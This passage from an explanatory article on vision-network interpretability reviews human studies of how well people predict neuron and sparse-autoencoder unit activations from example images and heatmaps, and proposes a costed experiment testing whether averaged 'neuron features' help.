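The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on the same neurons. Chance variation in the human results limits any such correlation to about 0.82, so there was little room for improvement. In a stronger test, the researchers used the program to pick the untested neurons predicted to be easiest and hardest, 42 of each in each of two networks, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the neurons predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard, with randomly chosen neurons in between.

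Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Networks that were better at classifying images tended to have lower scores. But the program uses the same test the participants took, including the low-activation references, so a neuron could also get a high score because the program eliminated the wrong answer.

### Pointing and describing

To prevent people from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect high activation. In the other, they describe in their own words what they think causes the activation. The study covers six vision transformers and uses the units of sparse autoencoders instead of the networks' own neurons, which are often polysemantic. Colin and colleagues analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

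In both tasks, participants saw nine top images, heatmaps of the active areas and a synthetic visualization. The researchers made the heatmaps by hiding random parts of each image and recording how the activation changed. They scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. A click on a spot with the average value scored 50, and one on the strongest spot scored 100.

The median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose networks of similar size, including CLIP and DINOv2. People could not have reached these scores by eliminating a wrong answer, because the task offered none, so they learned something about where these units respond. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) also found that units from general-purpose networks were harder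 to locate.

Confidence was a poor guide to understanding. People were most confident when describing units from DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between different people's descriptions. A picture that seems easy to interpret may still mislead, which is a reason to test neuron features instead of relying on how clear they look.

Units with small active areas seem easier to understand. Across the six networks, the score for clicks had a correlation of 0.91 with how concentrated the activations were. But six networks is a very small sample, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual neurons in the forced-choice task.

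*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* includes a user study of AlexNet and concludes that the principal components of the network's activations are easier to interpret than its neurons. A neuron feature could summarise a principal component just as easily, by averaging the patches that score highest on it.

### Would an average help as much?

These studies measured how much separate images or synthetic visualizations help people predict a neuron's response. None of them showed people an average of the images, so it is unknown whether an average would help as much.

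Seeing the average could make a neuron easier or harder to predict than seeing the separate patches. Details that the patches don't share fade in the average, so a person has less need to guess which part of the picture matters. But if nine patches show dogs in different poses, anyone can see that they are all dogs, while their average may be a brown blur.

The automated score uses DreamSim, which represents each image as a list of numbers and measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two lists. If every list is first scaled to a length of 1, the average similarity between a query image and nine references equals the dot product of the query's list and the average of the nine reference lists. The score therefore compares each query with an average, and it predicts people's choices well. This doesn't show that neuron features would work as well, because they average pixels rather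 than these lists. Two dogs facing opposite ways can have similar lists even when their pixels differ.

The forced-choice task could settle the question with a few changes. Averaging the existing reference images wouldn't be a fair test, because they are whole photographs and the important part is in a different place in each. The experiment needs patches cut out around the highest activation:

1. Divide the ImageNet photographs into two halves. Use the first half to find each neuron's top patches and compute its neuron feature, and the second half to supply the query patches, so that no query patch is part of the average.
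2. Choose neurons at random from each convolutional layer of VGG-M, leaving out dead ones.
3. In each trial, show one query patch with a high activation and one with a low activation. Include pairs with similar average colours, because an average preserves colour better than shape and people might otherwise succeed by matching colours alone.
4. Assign each participant to one of the groups below, and use the same neurons and query patches for every group.

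| What the group sees | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No references | Measures what people can guess |
| The neuron feature | Tests the average alone |
| Nine of the top patches | Tests separate images |
| The neuron feature and the nine patches | Tests whether the average adds anything |
| The neuron feature of a different neuron in the same layer | Checks whether any plausible picture raises accuracy |

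No participant would see low-activation references, so none could use them to eliminate an answer. A second round could take the high-activation query patches from the 99th percentile to test whether the average helps with weaker responses.

In theory, the neuron feature should help people predict a neuron about as well as the patches do in the first layer, where patterns are simple and line up, but less well in the fifth. The existing studies provide little evidence about the first layer, because Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first convolutional layers, whose filters people can inspect directly.

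The cost would be modest. In the 2023 study, 63 participants each completed 40 trials for $2.79, which gave 30 responses for each of 84 neurons. Five groups of that size would need 315 people and about $880 in payments. Testing 84 neurons in each of VGG-M's five layers would allow a proper comparison between layers, but would take 1,575 people and about $4,400, plus fees and the cost of replacing participants who fail the quality checks.
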